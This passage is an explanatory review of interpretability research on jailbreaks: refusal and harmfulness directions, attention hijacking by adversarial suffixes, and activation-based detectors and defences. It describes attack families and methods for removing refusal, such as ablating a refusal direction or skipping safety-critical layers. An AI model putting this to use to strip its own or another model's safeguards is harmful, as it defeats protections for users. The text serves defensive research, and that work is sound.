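# Jailbreak patterns inside large language models: whether they can be found and used for defence

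## Activations, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, although its experts now need longer to find one for certain models. Many defences check only the text that goes into or comes out of a model. But a model also computes millions of intermediate numbers while processing a prompt, and researchers have searched these for activity that distinguishes a successful jailbreak from an ordinary prompt or a refused one. Such activity is called adversarial neural patterns, after a 2025 conference talk. Researchers still disagree about whether these patterns can be found reliably and whether they are useful for defence.

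### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

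Nearly all current chatbots are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after that layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so something that an early layer writes there (that the request concerns a weapon, for instance) stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it. It also means that researchers can split the final state into the contributions of individual parts.

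The attention term comes from attention heads, many per layer, which move information between tokens. Each head weights the current token and every earlier one, then copies in information from them according to those weights. The MLP term comes from a multilayer perceptron, a block that processes one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons, each a single number whose value depends on the input. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Much research therefore looks for directions, which are vectors in activation space, usually involving many neurons, along which a concept appears to vary. The survey treats the idea that concepts lie along directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

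After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal starts as a high probability on an opening such as "Sorry".

### How training produces refusal

A model that has only learned to predict text does not consistently refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts with example answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. Some of the prompts are harmful and are paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that refusals making up about 5% of the training set were often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Other methods train the model to favour the preferred of two responses.

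This procedure doesn't specify where in the network refusal should arise or what should trigger it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording in harmful training prompts as well as with the harmful part, and then refuse innocent requests that share the wording, a problem known as over-refusal.

The training method also affects how a model separates harmful from harmless prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three open-weight models, with eight or nine billion parameters, in three ways: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. In all three models, each method produced a different direction separating harmful from harmless prompts, and the direction from reasoning-based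 fine-tuning differed most from the other two. The ORPO runs used a different set of prompts, so part of their difference may come from the data. The gap between plain and reasoning-based fine-tuning is harder to attribute to the data, and it suggests that a pattern found in one model may not carry over even to another trained from the same base model.

### Families of jailbreak

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism they exploit. Other taxonomies cut the field differently, but five kinds matter most here:

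- Optimised suffixes are machine-made strings, usually unreadable, that follow a harmful request and make refusal less likely.
- Role-play casts the model as a character or places the request inside a fiction.
- Encodings disguise the surface of a request while leaving its meaning recoverable.
- Persuasion applies social pressure, such as appeals to authority or emotion.
- Many-turn attacks spread the intent over a conversation whose separate messages look harmless.

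Giarrusso and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues, who attributed jailbreaks to two failures of training. In one, the training to be helpful conflicts with the training to be safe. In the other, refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can do, so the model can interpret a disguised request but hasn't been trained to refuse it. If different families of jailbreak exploit different failures, there is no obvious reason to expect them all to leave the same trace inside the model.

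### Counting successes and errors

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield harmful output, but researchers disagree about what counts as harmful. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that search the response for refusal phrases, have another model score it, or check it against a company's usage policy. The same attack can get very different scores in different papers. A response without a refusal phrase may still be evasive or off topic, and Huang and colleagues count a success only when the model completely answers the original question.

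The choice of test prompts can matter as much as the judge. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, 6.7% of attacks from one collection succeeded against the reasoning-trained Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45.3% from another. Their figures also show why attack success should be measured alongside refusals of harmless prompts. Plain fine-tuning cut the same model's attack success rate on the first collection from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look alarming from 6.0% to 59.6%.

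Current models can have low break rates per attempt and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, put the chance of breaking a model in one attempt on chemical-weapons requests at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, an attacker who tried 50 times at 1.4% would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The research organisation FAR.AI instead measures the cost of breaking a model. In its July 2026 test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

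Evaluating a detector also requires its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are jailbreaks, and a detector misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It catches 90 jailbreaks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct.

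### Tools for looking inside

The simplest method is to compare averages. A researcher records activations at the same layer for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Nguyen and colleagues computed theirs from 256 pairs of prompts.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and the researcher fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples. Probes with many parameters can fit noise, so researchers often retrain the probe on random labels and measure how much its accuracy drops.

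The logit lens applies the model's last step, which converts activations into word probabilities, at an earlier layer. This gives a rough estimate of the model's likely next words partway through its computation. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a word ranked first at layer 10 may no longer rank highly by the final layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

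All of these only read the network. Ablation interferes with it: the researcher removes a direction, neuron, head or layer and observes what changes in the output. To remove a direction w from an activation h, one computes

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which takes out the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest. Activation patching, in the account that Heimersheim and Nanda give in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), overwrites activations in one run with saved activations from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts about where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are. They copied a single activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and the answer changed from Rome to Paris. The equivalent experiment for jailbreaks copies activations from a refused prompt into a jailbroken run to see whether the refusal comes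 back. Steering adds a direction v while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets how hard to push and which way.

### Correlation and cause

A probe that identifies jailbreaks with high accuracy relies on something that correlates with them. This might be the mechanism that defeats refusal, but it might also be odd spelling or prompt length.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show what different kinds of evidence can support. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, because something else encoded in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown a causal effect for the prompts tested, but cannot yet claim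 to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or one that would work the same way under new jailbreaks. The hardest question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it, and even a correct answer applies only to that run.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relied on were good indicators but had little influence on the model's behaviour. The experiments used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few simpler features. Removing the features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own output flipped that output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe. Barez and colleagues point out that an ablation that changes nothing can also mislead, because the model may have a backup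 route.

Repairing a model requires knowing what causes jailbreaks to work, but a detector can rely on a pattern that only correlates with them, as long as the correlation holds for new attacks.

### The CyberArk talk

Mark Cherp and Shaked Reiner of the security company CyberArk used the phrase "adversarial neural patterns" in the title of their talk at the RSAC 2025 conference. They compared their method to an MRI scan for neural networks. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025), they worked on open models such as Llama 3 with TransformerLens, a tool that exposes a model's activations. Cherp's *Unlocking New Jailbreaks with AI Explainability* (2025) describes the same three analyses in more detail.

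One of the three analyses, ablation, switches off parts of the network. The researchers give the model a harmful prompt that it refuses, then skip one layer at a time by passing the layer's input straight to the next layer. If skipping a layer makes the model answer, they count that layer as safety-critical. They can do the same with neurons. Ablation is the only one of the three analyses that yields causal evidence, although skipping a whole layer also disrupts everything else the layer does.

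Another method measures each layer's tendency to produce refusal words such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", much as the logit lens would. It classifies layers with a low tendency as weak. The measurement is correlational, and it could miss a layer that contributes to refusal in a form that does not yet resemble any word.

In the remaining analysis, the researchers run a harmful request with and without a jailbreak and list the neurons whose activity differs most. They repeat this over many topics to see which neurons recur. The two prompts differ in wording as well as in outcome, so some of those neurons may be responding only to the extra text. Adding text of similar length that fails to jailbreak the model would be a useful control.

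Cherp hypothesizes that safety training fits too closely to direct, explicit requests and leaves indirect ones less protected, but notes that "these mechanisms remain unverified".

### An attack present, or a refusal missing

Cherp also suggests two ways to build a detector. It could watch for neurons that activate only on adversarial prompts, or that pass some threshold when one arrives. Or it could monitor refusal activity across the layers and flag prompts that suppress it.

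A detector of the attack itself has to recognise the traces that attacks leave in a model's activations. If suffixes and role-play leave different traces, it needs examples of both and may miss new types of attack. A missing refusal signal seems more general, since a successful jailbreak by definition ends without a refusal, but a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, also produces no refusal signal. The missing signal is therefore informative only if the activations still mark the request as harmful, so it matters whether models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

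When training a probe, it is easy to confuse harmfulness with refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a linear probe meant to predict refusal. Its positive examples were harmful prompts that the model had refused, identified by phrases like "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens of the response, and its negative examples were harmless prompts. Such a probe could score well by recognising harmful requests alone. In a successful jailbreak, the request is harmful but the model does not refuse, so the training data do not determine how the probe would classify it.

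Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this kind of work. Some hold that a few directions in activation space represent harmfulness and refusal, and that jailbreaks succeed by disturbing them. Others trace each attack to particular tokens, attention heads and neurons, and expect the details to differ between attacks. Sceptics argue that no single pattern exists, because refusal is spread over many dimensions and different jailbreaks defeat it in different ways. Some researchers who build detectors think a trained probe can be useful even if nobody understands what it has learned to recognise.

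## The case that a few directions carry harm and refusal

On this view, a harmful request shifts a model's activations along a direction that tracks harm. This causes a shift along a second direction just before the answer begins, which makes a refusal likely. A jailbreak works by shrinking one or both shifts. Jailbreaks can be written in many ways, but if this account is right, a defender could ignore most of that variety and monitor the model's activations along these two directions.

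If this view is right, removing the refusal direction should stop a model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Successful jailbreaks should lower the activation along the harm direction, the refusal direction, or both. A correction derived from one kind of jailbreak should also help against other kinds.

### From two averages to a direction

Most of this research finds its directions by difference-in-means. Given a set H of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones, the direction at a chosen layer and token is

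r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over x in H − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over x in B

where h(x) is the activation that prompt x produces there. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. To score a new prompt, a researcher projects its activation onto r:

score(x) = h(x)·r / ‖r‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. The harmful prompts score 6.2 on average and the harmless ones 1.2, and the midpoint is 3.7.

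A plain harmful request with activation (6, 4) would score (6×3 + 4×4)/5 = 6.8, well on the harmful side. If a jailbroken version of the same request produced (7, −2), it would score (7×3 − 2×4)/5 = 2.6, on the harmless side. Some studies divide the score by the length of the activation to get the cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. In this example, it falls from 0.94 to 0.36.

The example also shows what the two standard interventions do. Adding r to the average harmless activation, (2, 0), gives the average harmful one, (5, 4). Ablating r sets every prompt's score to zero, so the plain harmful request moves from (6, 4) to (1.92, −1.44).

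Like a probe, difference-in-means can pick up prompt length or any other difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Matching the prompts helps with that but doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal, because a well-trained model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

The main evidence for this view comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Template tokens are fixed markers that the chat format adds around a message, for example to show where the model's reply should start.

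This produced one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token. The researchers tested each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when they ablated it and best caused them when they added it, while changing little else.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and produced answers that a separate safety classifier rated unsafe. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

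The direction also seems fairly specific to refusal. Without it, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Most other scores for knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic also stayed within the margin of error. But the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which includes questions on misinformation and conspiracies. Arditi and colleagues suggest that those questions are close to the kind that models refuse.

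This evidence is causal, unlike a probe's accuracy, and it holds in both directions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extends the result by applying the method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and sorts its prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by whether they were harmful. Wang et al. (2025) report in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction found in one language also works in other languages if the model has had safety training in them.

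These findings don't rule out other refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Arditi and colleagues call their study an existence proof and caution that the result may not hold for proprietary or larger models.

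They also leave open what the direction represents. They call it a refusal direction because of what it does, but it might represent harm or danger. The yoga answer fits either interpretation, since the model refused and gave danger as its reason.

### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Editing activations can control refusal, but that doesn't show that jailbreaks defeat it in the same way. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. CyberArk's comparison of neurons lacked a control like the random suffix.

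At the last token before the answer, the model's activations on harmful instructions had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high with the random suffix but fell with the adversarial suffix to about the level of the 128 harmless instructions used for comparison.

To find out why, they projected the output of each attention head onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these heads' contributions. The heads normally attend mainly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content, but with the suffix present, much of their attention moved to the suffix. Later work, including *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), examined this mechanism, which became known as attention hijacking, more closely.

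The result fits the view well, since an unreadable string lowered the quantity that controls refusal. But it rests on one model and one suffix, a limit that Arditi and colleagues state. In this experiment, they also only measured the heads and didn't restore the heads' normal output to see whether the refusal came back.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which difference-in-means mixes together. When they removed the fixed template tokens after the instruction, models refused far fewer harmful requests, even though the requests were unchanged. This suggested that refusal might form while the model processes those tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last template token, right before the answer.

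Mistakes help distinguish harm from refusal, because in these cases the model answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues first located two clusters of activations, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token, this reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused or answered.

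The second result could also have another explanation, which is that the template tokens encode harm too and the model misjudges some requests by the time it reaches them. To test this, the researchers took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone.

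Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which recognising harm and refusing would produce opposite answers. After a request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In their example, the request is for help making a cake, and the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

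The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than it appears, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word and the refusal direction might produce it regardless of how the model represents the cake. The same test with a request about making a bomb is more convincing. The unsteered answer is "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". If that direction carried harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". It seems more likely that the refusal direction promotes the words of refusal, while the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request.

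The harmfulness direction may also form before refusal training. *OLMo* is an open language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The paper *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions taken from late in pretraining, before the model learned to act as a chatbot, could steer the finished chat model. The effect was modest, and directions from later in training steered it much better. Still, if models learn some representation of harm from ordinary text, it is less surprising that this representation can remain when refusal fails.

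Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell across the jailbreak prompts they tested, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them, which they offer as an explanation of how those jailbreaks work. They used this finding to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the cluster its activation resembles. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly. Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained specifically to flag harmful text, classified 17.8% correctly.

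All of those prompts were harmful, so Latent Guard missed a quarter of them and Llama Guard 3 missed more than four in five. But persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best categories. Across all the jailbreak methods tested, the researchers describe its performance as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's. The comparison shows that the model's activations can contain usable information about harm that a text classifier misses. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how Latent Guard would do against the best current text classifiers.

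Latent Guard has another advantage for open-weight models. It kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, because the harm signal hardly changed. However, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A detector that uses harmfulness directions may therefore need examples from each category it is supposed to cover.

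### One vector against many jailbreaks

If jailbreaks have a common internal effect, undoing the effect of one kind should weaken the others. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this with 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts on seven open models. For each kind that worked well on a model, they recorded activations at the last instruction token, in a middle layer, for 282 harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted each request's activation without the jailbreak from its activation with it, and called the average difference a jailbreak vector.

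They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed successful jailbreaks, of the same kind and of every other kind, that they had not used to build that vector. All of these prompts succeeded without steering, so the starting attack success rate was 100%. The table gives the average rate with steering. The column for reduced vectors gives the rate when the researchers first removed the part of each jailbreak vector along the harmfulness direction.

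| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Reduced vectors | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

A vector built from unreadable suffixes stopped all the jailbreaks in the test on both Vicuna models and on Qwen, even those written in ordinary sentences. Some of this effect is just disruption, since a random vector of the same length also blocked 15% to 43% of attacks. But the random vector sometimes led to off-topic answers, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly led to direct refusals.

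Removing the harm component made the vectors much less effective in six of the seven models, so lowering the harm signal seems to be an important mechanism that these jailbreaks share. But it isn't the whole explanation, because the reduced vectors still beat the random one in every model and worked almost as well as the originals in MPT 7B. The jailbreaks that lowered the harm signal most also didn't have the highest success rates.

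A weaker interpretation of these results is that a strong enough push towards refusal might block any jailbreak, however it works. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one moves the model's activations towards that direction. Ball and colleagues confirmed that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions. The experiment shows that one correction can reverse many attacks, which is useful for a defender, but the attacks may still have got past refusal in different ways.

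The correction also reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen, where the correction had its best result in the table. Ball and colleagues point out that tuning the strength of the correction might reduce this loss.

A smaller study also supports the idea that resistance to jailbreaks depends on simple structure in activation space. In *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found what they call safety patterns by comparing just a few pairs of contrasting queries. Models became easier to jailbreak when the researchers weakened these patterns and harder when the researchers strengthened them.

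Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, compared jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3.1-8B with jailbreaks that failed, so every prompt was malicious. A probe on the activations told the two apart with at most 69.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the text. Chia and Pan also projected the activations into a few dimensions and pushed prompts from the failed group towards the successful one. Of 99 prompts that had looked promising in early trials, only nine shifted significantly. Telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones is much harder than telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

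### Whether attacks hide the harm or only stop the refusal

People who hold this view disagree about which of the two signals, harm or refusal, jailbreaks suppress. This matters greatly to defenders because a detector like Latent Guard can read the harm signal only if it survives the attack. If the attack erases it, the model's internal representation of the jailbroken prompt resembles that of a harmless one.

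*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) sets out both sides. It cites a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues object that the study used only one model and two types of jailbreak, and in their own experiments the harm signal fell in most models. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that left that signal largely intact, and Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction.

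Some of this conflict comes from where the researchers measured. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at the last template token, which track refusal according to Zhao. A suffix could lower that signal without changing the harm signal at the request, so the result from Arditi and colleagues is compatible with that of Zou and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja also found that position matters when they edited activations to restore refusals. The instruction tokens had the most effect in early layers, while punctuation and template tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect in later layers.

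But Ball and colleagues read the last instruction token, just as Zhao and colleagues did, so the choice of token can't explain everything. Three other differences probably contribute:

- *Falling and crossing over.* Ball and colleagues measured how far the harm signal dropped compared with the plain request. Zhao and colleagues asked which cluster the activation was closer to. In the worked example, a drop from 6.8 to 4.5 is large, but it leaves the prompt above the midpoint of 3.7. Both groups could be right about the same prompt.
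- *What the last instruction token belongs to.* When a prompt ends with a suffix or an order to stay in character, that token is part of the attack, not the request. A weaker harm signal there doesn't mean that it has weakened at the words describing the harm.
- *Depth.* Ball and colleagues used middle layers, whereas Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap most at mid-depth and separate only in late layers. A harm reading from the middle of a model may therefore include some refusal.

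Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measuring harm at the request and at the start of the answer in the same prompts. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, then placed both in four role-play scenarios. Across four models and two test sets, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

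For each position, they subtracted the average activation of the harmless twins from that of the harmful requests. They did this once for the plain prompts, which gives a contrast r, and once for the role-play prompts, which gives a contrast δ. Then they calculated how much of the original contrast remained:

ρ = (δ·r) / ‖r‖²

A ρ of 1 means that role-play left the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and a ρ of 0 means that none of it remained along that direction. In the late layers of three models, when role-play overcame a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, ρ over the template tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

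In these attacks, most of the harm signal remained at the request, but little of it appeared where the answer began, as Zhao's account predicts. In two of the three models, the role-play prompts also lacked a standard system message that the plain prompts had, which might have affected the numbers. The third model, Gemma, had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested causation by adding the missing contrast back at the start of the answer. Refusals returned, in some settings for every request. They chose those settings using the same requests they tested them on, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. Steering at this position can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a related experiment on held-out requests, an edit meant to counteract the role-play scenario raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 percentage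 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. For role-play, reading the harm signal at the request therefore seems more promising than repairing the refusal signal later.

Role-play is, however, a favourable case for a detector that looks for harm in the prompt, because the harmful request is still stated openly. Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack lowered only the refusal signal, an attack that rewrites the request lowered the harm signal, and an attack that hides the request in code lowered both. The detector may therefore pick up very little harm signal in the last two attacks.

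## The case that each attack can be traced to particular tokens, attention heads and neurons

A drop in the harm or refusal signal shows that a jailbreak has had an effect, but not how it worked. To find out, some researchers take a successful jailbreak and trace which tokens the model used, which attention heads carried the information and which neurons responded. They aim to find a step that a defender can interrupt.

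This kind of explanation can be tested. Blocking the step it identifies should make the attack fail, and recreating that step in a failed attempt should make the attempt succeed. Weakening the step should do little damage to the model's handling of ordinary prompts, which shouldn't depend on it much. But a step found in suffix attacks may have no counterpart in role-play or encoding attacks, in which case a defender has to trace each family of attacks separately.

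### Where a suffix acts

The most complete trace so far is of adversarial suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied suffixes made with GCG, the optimisation method that many later suffix attacks build on. They made 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and paired each with 741 harmful instructions, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. A separate classifier graded the responses from 0 to 1, and they counted a grade of 0.65 or more as a success.

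Each suffix was optimised for only one instruction, but most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call this share a suffix's universality, and they wanted to know what the strongest suffixes had in common.

In these prompts, the last template tokens come between the suffix and the answer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the suffix can affect the answer either through the template tokens, which attend to it before the answer starts, or directly, when the answer's tokens attend to it. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one route at a time across all layers.

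Blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking the other routes did so only occasionally. To check whether the suffix worked only by getting the model to open with a word like "Sure", the researchers repeated the test with the opening of a compliant answer already in place. For most suffixes, blocking the template route still made more than 60% of the attacks fail, so the suffix does more than supply an opening.

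They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful instruction, but only one had jailbroken the model. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Also copying the output for the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate only slightly more.

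The copied output also contains information from the instruction that reached the template tokens, so this experiment doesn't isolate the suffix's effect. Combined with the blocking experiment, though, it locates the critical step at a few tokens just before the answer. Arditi and colleagues had measured the refusal signal in the same place.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

To see what happens at those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output comes from each part of the prompt. In any layer, the output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones. If yᵢ is the contribution of token i, added up over all heads, and Y is the total, then the dominance of a group of tokens T is

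D(T) = (Σ yᵢ over i in T)·Y / ‖Y‖²

The dominance score has the same form as the ρ that Chowdhury and colleagues used for role-play. The scores of all parts of a prompt add up to 1. Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction (1, 0) and everything else (0, 1). The total, Y, is (4, 2), so ‖Y‖² is 20. The suffix then scores (3×4 + 1×2)/20 = 0.7, the instruction 0.2 and the rest 0.1.

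In an example with a successful GCG suffix, the instruction's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Using 30 harmful instructions, the researchers then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting orders and a hand-written jailbreak that pressures the model to cooperate. Averaged over the upper half of the network, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the instruction contributed very little.

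This is the attention hijacking that Arditi and colleagues saw in eight heads. It weakens the refusal signal because little information about the harmful request reaches the tokens where refusal forms.

Hijacking also helps to explain why some suffixes work so widely. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was highest in layer 20, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance. A similar trend appeared when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused, so the correlation isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. The researchers also measured only how much a suffix contributes, not which directions in activation space it pushes along.

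### Turning down the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that doesn't require training or knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix. It ranks all contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, across every head and layer, by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1.

They tested the defence on 1,500 GCG prompts, chosen so that about 60% succeeded against each undefended model. That rate therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. To check whether the defence damaged the models, they used MMLU and AlpacaEval, which has another model compare the answers with a reference model's.

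| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The losses were about two points or less, which supports the idea that ordinary prompts don't rely much on such concentrated attention. The defence worked best on the model in which the researchers had studied hijacking most closely. On Llama, nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

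### Seven attacks at the same two heads

Other jailbreaks might affect the same parts of the network in a different way. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama.

They first trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then used the logit lens to translate the direction they found into words. In Llama 2 7B, the harmful side corresponded to "Sorry" and the harmless side to "Sure". Next, they scored every attention head and MLP layer by how much its output favours "Sorry" over "Sure":

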